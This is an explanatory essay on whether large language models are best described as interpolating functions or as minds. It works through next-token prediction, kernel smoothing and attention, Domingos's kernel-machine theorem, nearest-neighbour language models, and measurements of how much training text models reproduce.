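# Are large language models interpolating function approximators or minds?

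## What a language model computes and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such programs. They answer questions, write software and hold conversations. People disagree about what sort of thing they are. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) mentions that people have described them as language mimics, as databases and as blurry versions of the Web.

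The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, holds that a language model is a very flexible function, fitted to a great deal of text, that fills the gaps between its training texts. He adds that thinking of the model as a brain, rather than taking this "function view", makes it harder to understand. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, similarly complains that engineers have given psychological names to what he regards as familiar statistics, though he warns that these are working notes and probably contain mistakes. Many philosophers have moved the other way. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, write of language models that it has become "increasingly difficult to deny them any form of mentality".

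### Tokens, context and parameters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Jumping", for instance, may become "jump" and "ing". *GPTs for Those Who Know and Love OLS* (Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali) puts the average OpenAI token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and GPT-4o has about 200,000. Modern vocabularies are built up from single bytes, so tokens can represent any string, including misspellings and emoji.

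The context is the string of tokens the model receives when it makes a prediction. In a chat, it contains the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. Every model has a maximum context length, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3. Text further back than that has no effect on the output.

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the program. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them and Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Engineers set them during training and normally hold them fixed afterwards.

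In symbols, let S be the number of token types, x₁, …, xₜ the context and θ the full list of parameters. For each token type s the model returns a probability

p(s | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

and the S probabilities add up to one. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. With θ fixed, the same context always gives the same distribution, and that is the plain mathematical sense in which the model is a function. DeLong, in *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, compares it to the "function machines" of primary-school arithmetic, where something goes in, the machine burbles, and something comes out.

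A neural network turns the input into the output through a long chain of weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps in between. It converts each token into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) and passes these lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer uses an operation called attention to mix information from earlier positions into later ones. The network then produces one score for each token in its vocabulary.

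### One prediction, with numbers

Bilinski and colleagues use the example "Every week, the little girl and boy give treats to a furry, friendly", with the next word missing. A good model might assign a probability of 40% to "dog", 30% to "cat" and 10% to "guinea pig". These probabilities depend on the training text, so a model trained on cartoons would assign a higher one to "squirrel".

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the vocabulary has only four tokens, that "rabbit" has the remaining 20% probability, and that "guinea" is a separate token, followed by "pig". The network produces a score z for each token. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results.

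p(s) = exp(zₛ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_S))

| Token | Score z | exp(z) | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.39 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| cat | 1.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| rabbit | 0.69 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| guinea | 0.00 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The last column is the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token which actually came next:

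loss = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

If the next token is "cat", the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20. A model that gave "cat" a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over 200,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.2 whatever came next.

### How training sets the parameters

The first and longest stage is pre-training. Engineers collect a very large body of text, and the program predicts each token from the ones before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

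In the toy case, the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is that token's predicted probability, with one subtracted if the token is the one that actually came next. If that token was "cat", the slopes are +0.40 for "dog", −0.70 for "cat", +0.20 for "rabbit" and +0.10 for "guinea". A step downhill therefore raises the score of "cat" and lowers the other three, "dog" the most. Because the model uses the same parameters for every context, a step that improves this prediction also changes its predictions for other sentences.

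If a context appeared 100 times in the training text, followed by "cat" 60 times and "dog" 40 times, the model would minimize its average loss there by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The loss therefore favors probabilities that match the frequencies in the text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Bilinski and colleagues cite Meta's figure of 40 trillion for Llama 4.

All this closely resembles two standard statistical tasks, regression and classification. Regression fits adjustable numbers so that a formula tracks data. Its most common form, the ordinary least squares of Bilinski and colleagues' title, picks the coefficients that minimise squared error, which is the same as minimising a negative log probability if the errors follow a bell curve. Classification assigns a case to one of a fixed set of categories. A language model does both. It fits billions of coefficients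 to data to predict the next token, and the categories are the S token types. Statisticians have long used a simpler version, multinomial logistic regression, which has the same softmax and the same loss but computes its scores as weighted sums of the inputs. The network replaces those sums with a far more flexible function. DeLong (2025) therefore calls ChatGPT a "regression-and-classification engine" in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs* (MAMLMs are his "Modern Advanced Machine Learning Models").

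### From single predictions to text

The function gives a distribution over one token. To get a paragraph out of it, a second and much simpler program runs a loop:

1. Compute the next-token distribution for the current context.
2. Pick a token from it, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.
3. Append that token to the context, dropping the oldest token if the context is full.
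4. Repeat until the model picks a special token that marks the end.

If the draw in the toy example is "guinea", the next pass has "guinea" in its context and will put nearly all its probability on "pig". A 500-word answer takes about 670 passes, each evaluating the same function on a slightly longer string.

Operators can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides all the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of one half, the toy probabilities become 53% for "dog", 30% for "cat", 13% for "rabbit" and 3% for "guinea". Lower temperatures make "dog" even more likely. When a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, much of the variation comes from the draw rather than the function.

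### Model, chatbot and agent

Pre-training alone yields a base model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes it as a capable completion engine that cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. Engineers first train it on example prompts with good replies. Human raters then compare pairs of replies, and more training adjusts the parameters to make the kind of reply they prefer more likely. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. Post-training can use much less text than pre-training, which supplied 98% of the text used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

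A base model's probabilities estimate how human writing continues. A post-trained model is still a function from token strings to next-token distributions, but training on ratings or checked answers makes it favour tokens that lead to approved or correct replies, even when other tokens would be more likely in internet text.

The chatbot is this model plus the sampling loop and the software that manages turns. An agent also has tools. The surrounding program passes some of the model's output to a search engine, a calculator or a computer's command line, puts the results back into the context, and runs the loop again, sometimes repeating this for hours. An agent's behavior therefore depends on the model, the other programs and whatever the tools return.

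People use "language model" for all of these. Shanahan (2022) warned against this ambiguity in *Talking About Large Language Models*, where he distinguished the bare model from the system around it. In the dispute over the function view, the term properly means the network with its parameters fixed, whether base or post-trained, because that is what DeLong's definition describes. But his examples come from chatbots, including a request that ChatGPT find the web address of a particular edition of Machiavelli.

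The claim that a language model is a mind is also ambiguous, because it can refer to different entities. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the standard positions on machine understanding partly by whether they concern the language model or the chatbot trained on feedback. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity would have any mental states, and their candidates include the abstract function, the hardware running it, the model as it runs through a single conversation, and the character it adopts there. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects both the abstract model and the hardware in favour of a virtual entity tied to one conversation. Denying that a function could be a mind may therefore not contradict his view.

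### What "mind" may mean

The meaning of "mind" is at least as unclear. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take the question to be about beliefs, desires and intentions, which people ordinarily use to explain one another's actions. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have these states. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists also require an internal state that carries the content of the belief and helps produce behaviour in the right way. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy early in a conversation and the chatbot later leaves nuts out of a recipe. That may be enough for an interpretationist to say the chatbot believes the user is allergic, but a representationalist would also want evidence of such an internal state.

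Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Inferential understanding means grasping how sentences bear on one another. Referential understanding connects words to the things they are about, such as "Burundi" to a country and not only to other words.

Millière and Buckner distinguish a strict sense of reasoning from looser ones. In the strict sense, a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which presupposes that it has beliefs. In a looser sense, a system reasons if it applies a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject matter, such as the rule "if A then B; A; therefore B". Producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" would not count as reasoning in either sense, because it depends on that particular string.

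A further question is whether language models are conscious, meaning whether they have any experience at all. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. They also report a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

A system can have one of these without the others. A program might reason in the looser sense without experiencing anything, and a newborn baby presumably has experiences without drawing inferences from premises. So an argument that language models lack one of these things is not, by itself, an argument that they lack the others.

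### Four claims inside the function view

DeLong's position runs together several claims that a reader could accept or reject separately.

1. A language model computes a function from token strings to next-token distributions.
2. It handles new strings by interpolation, that is, by drawing on what followed similar strings in its training text.
3. This description explains the model's behaviour better than any description in mental terms.
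4. Mental descriptions of the model are therefore false, or at any rate useless.

A language model computes a function because of how engineers build it, and the formulas above are enough to show this. Whether it interpolates is an empirical question. Millière and Buckner define interpolation as prediction for inputs sufficiently similar to training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity", so the claim that a model interpolates is not definite until someone specifies that notion. Testing the claim then requires experiments on unfamiliar inputs and, preferably, an examination of the network's internal workings.

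To support the claim about explanation, one has to test a functional account and a mental account on the same behaviour and see which predicts more of it, or predicts it more simply. A model that only interpolates could still be easier to predict in terms of what it "believes", much as a chess program is easier to play against if one thinks about its plans.

DeLong says in his main text that words like "reasoning" and "planning" are not useful for systems this simple, even as metaphors. His subtitle, "It's not reasoning, it's interpolation", is the stronger claim that it is false to say they reason. That claim assumes that whatever interpolates does not reason. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas deny something very close to this assumption when they call pattern-matching a key ingredient of real intelligence. Extending the claim to belief, understanding or consciousness would require defending a similar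 assumption for each.

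## The argument that a language model averages over similar texts

DeLong made the case for the function view in two short posts in April 2025. The first was a reply to the economist Scott Cunningham, who had written about the "brain" of Claude after reading research on how that model plans its rhymes. Put together, the posts contain this argument:

1. A trained language model is a function from strings of words to continuations.
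2. The training text contains almost none of the strings that people might type. Leaving aside quotations, clichés and boilerplate, DeLong puts the chance that anyone has written a given twenty-word string before at under 0.1%.
3. For a new string, the model therefore has no stored continuation to return. It has to take strings "close" to the prompt, look at what followed them, and average.
4. Its output is therefore a summary of what people typically say in similar situations, which DeLong contrasts with "any form of 'thinking'".

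A language model is a function, and most possible long strings appear nowhere in its training text. The model therefore needs some way to continue strings it was not trained on, but these two facts don't show which way it uses. For example, "4,817 + 2,266 =" may well be missing from the training text. One function could average the answers to similar-looking sums, which would usually give a wrong answer near 7,000. Another could add the digits column by column and carry. Both would produce a continuation for the new string. In *Kernel Smoothing, Cargo Cults, & ChatGPT*, DeLong says that the model interpolates "somehow", and admits that it does so far better than he would expect from his intuitions about interpolation.

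### An invented web address

In DeLong's main example, he gave ChatGPT a citation for a letter by Machiavelli, printed in a 2008 Oxford edition of *The Prince*, and asked for the book's address on archive.org, a free online library. The correct address ends in "niccolomachiavel00nicc". ChatGPT gave one ending in "historicalpoliti02machuoft" and described it as the second volume of a different translation, with the letters included. That address didn't lead to a book, and DeLong then learned from Google Books that the second volume contains no letters.

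The function view explains this error well. The wrong address has the same form as the right one, with sixteen letters, two digits and the beginning of a name. A function that continues text as similar texts continued will tend to produce an address of that form. Blending several valid addresses normally produces one that doesn't work, although a blend of several good sentences may be a good sentence. ChatGPT made a similar error when DeLong asked about a series of novels by Jenny Schwartz. It listed *Caldryn Rising*, *Whispers in the Void* and *The Concordant Flame*, which sound like typical space operas, instead of the actual volumes, *Stars Die*, *Hexes Fly* and *Rogues Lie*. On this view, a model does the same thing when it "hallucinates" as when it gets the answer right, a point Shalizi also makes.

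The example is weaker as evidence against a mind, because people who half remember a telephone number also give plausible wrong ones. DeLong also estimates that ChatGPT returns the correct address about a third of the time. Averaging many addresses would not produce those correct answers, so they need another explanation, such as an exact copy in the training text or the use of a search tool.

DeLong also tries to explain why chatbots are often good. If the model averages nearby text, the quality of the answer depends on which text is nearby. He thinks chatbots program well because few people post faulty programs as a joke, and that careful wording moves a prompt towards passages that informed people wrote. He describes training on human ratings as a change to the measure of closeness itself, so that strings which led to wrong or confusing continuations end up "far away from everything".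 Closeness then depends on the training and no longer means that two strings look alike.

### From nearest neighbours to attention

Statisticians have precise versions of "average the close ones", which Shalizi builds up in stages. Suppose we have inputs x₁, …, xₙ with known outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and want to guess the output for a new input x₀. The simplest method, nearest neighbours, finds the stored input most similar to x₀ and uses its output as the guess. A variant averages the outputs of the k most similar inputs, but it gives a very close neighbour and a fairly close one equal weight.

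In 1964 E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a weighted average instead:

f(x₀) = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, where wᵢ = K(xᵢ, x₀) / (K(x₁, x₀) + … + K(xₙ, x₀))

This method is called kernel smoothing. K is the kernel, a nonnegative function that measures similarity, and the division makes the weights add up to one.

Here is a small example modeled on DeLong's argument. The training text contains three contexts, each reduced to two coordinates, and we know which word followed each. The new prompt is at (2, 1). The kernel is K(u, v) = exp(u·v), where the dot product u·v multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

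| Stored context | Coordinates | Next word | Dot product with (2, 1) | Kernel | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| B | (0, 1) | cat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C | (1, −2) | dog | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The nearest neighbour is A, so a method that uses only that neighbour predicts "dog" with certainty. Using the two nearest neighbours gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 0.5 each. Kernel smoothing adds the weights of A and C, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.76 and "cat" 0.24.

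If the kernel is instead exp(u·Wv), where W is a matrix that sets the first coordinate to zero, the dot products become 0, 1 and −2. The weight of B rises to 0.71, and the top prediction becomes "cat". Changing the kernel can therefore reverse the prediction even when the stored texts and the prompt stay the same.

Attention, the operation that mixes information between positions in the network, is the same formula with a kernel of this kind. At each position the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position t is

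yₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

where the sums run over the positions up to t, and d is the number of coordinates in a key. The query takes the place of the new input x₀, the keys are the stored inputs and the values are the stored outputs. Networks run several of these smoothers side by side, each with its own matrices, and combine the results.

Shalizi credits Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) with the first published statement that attention is a form of kernel smoothing, in *Transformer Dissection*. The equivalence follows from algebra, but exp(u·v) is not a pure measure of closeness, because a long vector can score higher than an exact match. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, proved that an attention block can also reproduce smoothing with a Gaussian kernel, which does fall off with distance. The larger difference from the methods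 of 1964 is that training sets the matrices, and with them the measure of similarity. The phrase "learnable kernel smoother", from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), describes this.

### What attention averages over

None of this yet supports DeLong's third premise, because attention averages over the tokens in the current context, not over training texts as his argument requires.

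| | Averaging over training text | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Stored inputs | contexts in the training text | tokens in the present context |
| Values | the words that followed them | vectors computed from those same tokens |
| Result | a next-word distribution | a new vector for one position |

When a model processes "Every week, the little girl and boy give treats to a furry, friendly", attention at "friendly" averages vectors for the tokens in that sentence, such as "girl", "treats" and "furry", not vectors for other sentences about pets. A small network that is not a kernel smoother then processes the result, and the model repeats both steps in every layer.

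Shalizi distinguishes the two kinds of averaging. In a sketch in his notebook called "Take I", the machine looks back over the last several thousand words, finds similar contexts in the training data, smooths the distribution of the words that came next, and draws one. He then lists the sketch's problems: the real machine works on tokens instead of words, "similar" has not been defined, and the training data "isn't kept around for comparison". A model of the kind he describes has between a billion and a hundred billion parameters, far too few to hold its training text. "Take II" is closer to the real machine and drops the search through the training text. It turns tokens into vectors, smooths those vectors across the context, and passes the results through a network that scores every possible next token.

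In *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, DeLong explains language models by quoting Shalizi's Take I. He adds that the model is too small to store the training text and must be interpolating from a "lossy" compression of it. With that correction, the claim is that training sets the parameters so that the model behaves as if it averaged over its training text. Shalizi similarly writes of an "implicit smoothing across contexts", which he presumes has come to suit the kind of text found online. This may be true, but the formula for attention is not evidence for it, because the formula would be the same if the parameters encoded a procedure for long addition. The recent theory cited in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) also connects transformers with kernel smoothing, but for regression "in context", where the data points are in the prompt rather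 than in the training text.

Shalizi also doesn't mean the label as a put-down. He sets "It's just kernel smoothing" beside "You can do *that* with just kernel smoothing!?!" and writes that the equivalence takes nothing away from the engineering. He points out that able people worked on kernel methods for years without producing anything like a modern language model. If kernel smoothing alone accounted for the results, those earlier systems should have had them too, so the label can't fully explain them.

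### Gradient descent as a kernel machine

A theorem in Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) comes closer to supporting DeLong's argument, because its sum is over training examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss in small steps. A kernel machine predicts by adding up contributions from stored examples, each weighted by the example's similarity to the new input.

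The proof builds on the fact that a training step on one example also moves the model's output on other inputs. Let ∇y(x) be the list of slopes of the output at x, one slope for each parameter. Let ε be the step size and L′ᵢ the slope of the loss with respect to the output on training example xᵢ. A small step on that example changes the output at x by

−ε · L′ᵢ · (∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ))

In the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes of the output with respect to the weights at any point are that point's coordinates. If the training example is (1, 0), L′ is −1 and the step size is 0.1, the step adds 0.1 to w₁. That raises the output at (2, 1) by 0.2, which is 0.1 times the two points' dot product, listed as 2 in the table above.

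The trained model's output is its output before training plus all these small changes. Grouping them by training example, Domingos gets

y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here b is the output of the untrained model, and aᵢ reflects how much the loss on example i influenced the model during training. K, which Domingos calls the path kernel, is the dot product of the two lists of slopes, added up over training. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same adjustments to the parameters kept moving their outputs in the same direction. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", and doubts the usual view that deep learning discovers new representations of data. He thinks this also explains why networks can fail badly on inputs far from any training example.

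The result is looser than DeLong's averaging in several ways. Domingos notes that the coefficients aᵢ depend on the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient per example. They can also be negative, so the sum is not a weighted average of known continuations. He proved the theorem for infinitely small steps. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) extended it to finite steps with an error term, but could not derive a version for Adam, an optimiser widely used to train language models.

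The definition of the path kernel raises another objection. The kernel is computed from the network's slopes over the course of training, so it is itself learned. Statisticians usually choose a kernel in advance, and that choice limits which inputs count as similar, but the path kernel can make two inputs similar however different they look. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which can be any distance apart and still be close under his kernel. He replies, in effect, that gradient descent only selects among features supplied by a predefined function. But the predefined part is the network's formula, and its slopes at a given input also depend on the parameters, which training changes. If a network came to represent grammar or arithmetic, the kernel would reflect that knowledge and the theorem would still hold.

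In one experiment, Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on rows of 64 cells, each with two marks, to report whether the middle cell lay between the marks. Looking up the nearest stored row does not solve this task, because rows equally far from a given row can have different answers. After training on 1,024 examples by plain gradient descent, the network was right on all 2,016 possible rows. So a model can be an approximate kernel machine under the theorem and still compute the correct rule on every possible input.

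Their networks did worse on harder tests. With more than two marks, networks trained in the same way lost accuracy outside the training set, though switching to the Adam optimizer fixed this. A larger network that learned to fill in closed outlines scored 99.8% on a measure of overlap with the correct shape, but only 51% on a single, more convoluted outline. Courtois and colleagues read these failures as support for Domingos, and the failures do show that networks often don't fully learn the rule. But the theorem applies whether or not a network has learned the rule, so it cannot be used to predict whether training will produce a network that has.

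### Adding a real lookup

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built the machine described in Take I and attached it to a language model. They took a trained network with 247 million parameters and ran it again over its training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. For every token, they stored the token and the network's internal vector for the preceding context. To predict a new word, the system found the 1,024 stored contexts with the closest vectors and averaged their next words into a probability distribution, giving closer contexts more weight. It then mixed this distribution with the network's ordinary prediction, which kept about three quarters of the weight.

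The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Lower is better, and a model that always spread its probability evenly over 18 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 18. The lookup lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, and adding a cache of recent words from the test document lowered it to 15.79.

The lookup helped most with rare facts and names. One test passage about a nineteenth-century New Zealand rugby tour broke off after "a significant impact on the". The network gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The lookup found a training sentence about the captain of the same tour and gave the word a probability of 0.998. When Khandelwal and colleagues instead mixed in a model that matched short runs of words, perplexity fell by only about 0.2. The lookup's gain depended on how the network had learned to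 measure similarity between contexts.

Shalizi calls this result "very suggestive", and it does show that averaging over similar contexts predicts text well once a network has supplied the measure of similarity. But it also counts against a literal reading of DeLong. The lookup used the same text the network was trained on, so if the network were already averaging over that text with this kernel, adding the same average again should have helped little. Instead it cut perplexity by 14%, which means the network does something other than this smoothing with its training text.

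Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, studied the source of the gain using a similar network of 268 million parameters. They replaced the roughly 150 million stored contexts with a single trained table with one entry per token type, and fed it a vector from a slightly earlier point in the last layer. This recovered about 55% of the improvement without retrieval, so more than half of the benefit came from combining two representations of the same context. They also found that a fast, approximate search for neighbours worked better than an exact one, with a perplexity of 19.17 against 19.74. They suspect that the approximation prevents overfitting.

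Part of the gain does seem to need the stored examples. Perplexity kept falling as Xu and colleagues enlarged the store, and giving the trained table more entries did not close the gap. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a second network until it had memorised its training text and could predict it perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the first network's improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the lookup on the same test. These networks were small by present standards, and the experiments tested an addition to a language model, so they don't show how much of the unaided model's behaviour an average over training contexts would reproduce.

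### The Markov-chain description

Shalizi's second deflating description is that a language model is a Markov model, which follows from the fixed length of its context alone. A Markov model of order k predicts the next symbol from the last k symbols and ignores everything earlier. A language model with a maximum context of k tokens fits that definition exactly. Markov models of language are old, and students write small ones in a first programming course. The direct way to build one is to count what followed each context in the data, but most long contexts never occur there. On Shalizi's account, the network does the smoothing, which means it estimates probabilities for those contexts from the ones that do occur. Here too, he says "just a Markov model" but is surprised that anyone can do so much with one.

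The description implies that if a model generates text for long enough at a temperature above zero, the statistics of its output settle into a fixed pattern that no longer depends on the prompt. Shalizi cites a proof of this by Zekri and colleagues but adds that the process might be too slow to matter in practice.

A further consequence concerns memory, and Shalizi's favourite example is the "even process", a machine with two states. In state A it tosses a coin and writes 0 or 1. After a 0 it stays in A, and after a 1 it moves to B. In state B it always writes 1 and returns to A. Runs of 1s between 0s therefore always have even length, so 0110 can occur but 010 cannot. Predicting the next digit requires remembering only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, which takes a single bit.

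No Markov model of finite order can do this perfectly. If the context holds only 1s, the last 0 lies outside it, and the model cannot determine whether the number of 1s since then is odd or even. With a context of 1,000 digits this happens about once in 10¹⁵⁰ positions, so the loss of accuracy is negligible. Shalizi objects more to the waste. He argues that a Markov model needs a separate rule for each of many ever longer contexts, when one bit recording odd or even would be enough. That is true of a model that stores a table of contexts. But the order of a Markov model limits only which tokens it can use, and a network could in principle count the 1s since the last 0 in its context and apply one rule to all contexts.

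Generated text loosens the limit further, because many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the context. Suppose a model writes the name of the state before each digit: A0A1B1A0A0A1B1. A context of two tokens is enough to continue this string correctly forever. Either 0 or 1 follows "A" with equal probability, B follows "A1", and A follows "B1". Deleting the letters leaves 0110011, an exact sample of the even process, which no finite-order Markov model of the digits alone could keep generating correctly. The string with its letters still comes from a Markov model, but the missing bit of memory is now in the text, and it lasts as long as the model keeps copying it forward before it drops out of the context. The length of the context still limits how much a model can carry forward this way, unless the model is part of an agent that can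 save notes to a file and read them later.

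## How little of the possible input training text covers

Counting the possible strings is an easy way to check DeLong's premise that the training text contains almost none of the strings people might type. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ strings of twenty tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. GPT-4o's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁶.

A corpus can't contain more different twenty-token strings than it has tokens, because each one starts at a different token. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a pre-training corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens for its model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion for another recent model, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) cites 36 trillion for Qwen3. A corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens covers at most one in 10⁸¹ of the possible twenty-token strings, and tripling its size makes no real difference.

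### Counting only plausible English

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, such as "of seven of Tuesday ing the", and their absence from the corpus hardly matters because nobody will type them. We can count the rest using entropy, a measure introduced by Claude Shannon. The entropy of a text is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to identify the next symbol once the earlier ones are known. If the entropy is h bits per symbol, there are about 2ⁿʰ plausible strings of n symbols.

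Twenty tosses of a coin, for example, have 2²⁰ possible outcomes, about a million. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, each toss carries only 0.47 bits, and the formula gives about 670 plausible outcomes, most with no more than a few tails.

*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports Shannon's range for the entropy of printed English as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, for sequences of 100 letters. A language model's average loss is also an estimate of entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) obtains an average loss of 2.56 nats per token, or 3.7 bits. To compare the two estimates, we need the average length of a token, which *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports as 4.79 characters in web text. At that rate, twenty tokens are about 96 characters.

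| Assumption | Bits in 20 tokens | Number of strings | Share in 12.5 trillion tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination of 50,000 tokens | 312 | 10⁹⁴ | one in 10⁸¹ |
| 1.3 bits per character | 125 | 3 × 10³⁷ | one in 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.7 bits per token | 74 | 2 × 10²² | one in 1.4 billion |
| 0.6 bits per character | 57 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | one in 16,000 |

The correction removes more than fifty zeros, but coverage is still minute. These figures are rough. A model's loss is an upper bound on the true entropy, which makes the count too high. But the loss is an average over tokens that mostly have a lot of text before them, while the opening words of a string are harder to predict, which makes the count too low. Scheibner and colleagues found that characters keep getting slightly easier to predict even after 10,000 characters of context. Coverage of longer prompts would be minute even if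 entropy fell to a tenth of a bit per character, because there would be about 10⁶⁰ plausible prompts of 2,000 characters.

DeLong estimates that there are more than 10²¹ coherent fifteen-word sentences. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) cites 4.55 bits per word for a strong model of that time, which gives 3.5 × 10²⁰ fifteen-word strings, so his figure is about right. The same rate gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ twenty-word strings. To cover even 0.1% of those, people would need to have written about 200 billion times as much text as Motif 3's corpus contains.

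This still doesn't settle DeLong's figure of under 0.1% for the chance that someone has already written a given twenty-word string. The formula treats all plausible strings as about equally likely, which is a poor approximation at this length. People write "please do not hesitate to contact me if you have any questions" every day, but most other strings of that length once or never. A string that someone actually writes is therefore much more likely to be in the corpus than one picked uniformly at random from the plausible strings. Measuring how much more likely requires searching the corpus.

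### Searching the training text

In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens. They had Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete. They then measured the share of strings in each set that appeared nowhere in the Pile.

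| String length | New strings, Pythia-12B | New strings, human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Twenty words are about 27 tokens. A 27-token string can appear in the Pile only if its first ten tokens do, so at most about 2% of the twenty-word strings in the human text can have appeared there. That limit includes the quotations and boilerplate that DeLong sets aside. The longest string ending at each token of the human text that also appeared in the Pile was, on average, under five tokens long.

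In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched for strings closer to the length DeLong has in mind. They collected replies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models to 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for a travel post or a tutorial, and looked for exact matches in 10 terabytes of web text. Nearly every reply contained a match of 30 characters. About 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, which is around sixteen words, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. A reply counts if any one of its hundreds of overlapping 100-character strings matches, so the share of individual strings that match is probably far below 2.5%. People writing on the same tasks produced fewer matches, apart from some film reviewers who had plagiarised.

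DeLong's figure is therefore plausible for original prose, although neither study measured it directly, and "ever been written down" covers far more text than either study searched. But his exceptions are large. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the documents set aside from the Pile shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% matched it over their full 1,000 tokens.

### How much models copy

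In Merrill and colleagues' table, the model's short strings are slightly more likely to be new than the human ones, and its long strings are less likely to be. They report that the first study of this kind, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues' *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), found the opposite. Its models, which were smaller and trained on up to 40 gigabytes of text, repeated short strings more than people did and long strings less. Merrill and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference, and in their own tests larger models copied more. The average longest match grew from about four tokens in a model with 70 million parameters to about six in Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion. Much of what Pythia-12B copied was software licences and standard code.

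Sampling settings matter even more. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of new ten-token strings fell from 93% to 71%. When Merrill and colleagues searched for the most probable continuation overall, the output included 408 consecutive tokens from the training text. Pythia assigns extra probability to continuations that complete a string from its training text, but at normal settings, sampling usually picks a different continuation.

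The amount of overlap also depends on the task. Among the models Aerni and colleagues tested, 7% to 15% of the text lay in matches of at least 50 characters. That share was more than 27% for encyclopedia entries and lowest for creative writing. When the models wrote news stories, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training data ended as for later events, so stock journalistic phrases can't explain all of it.

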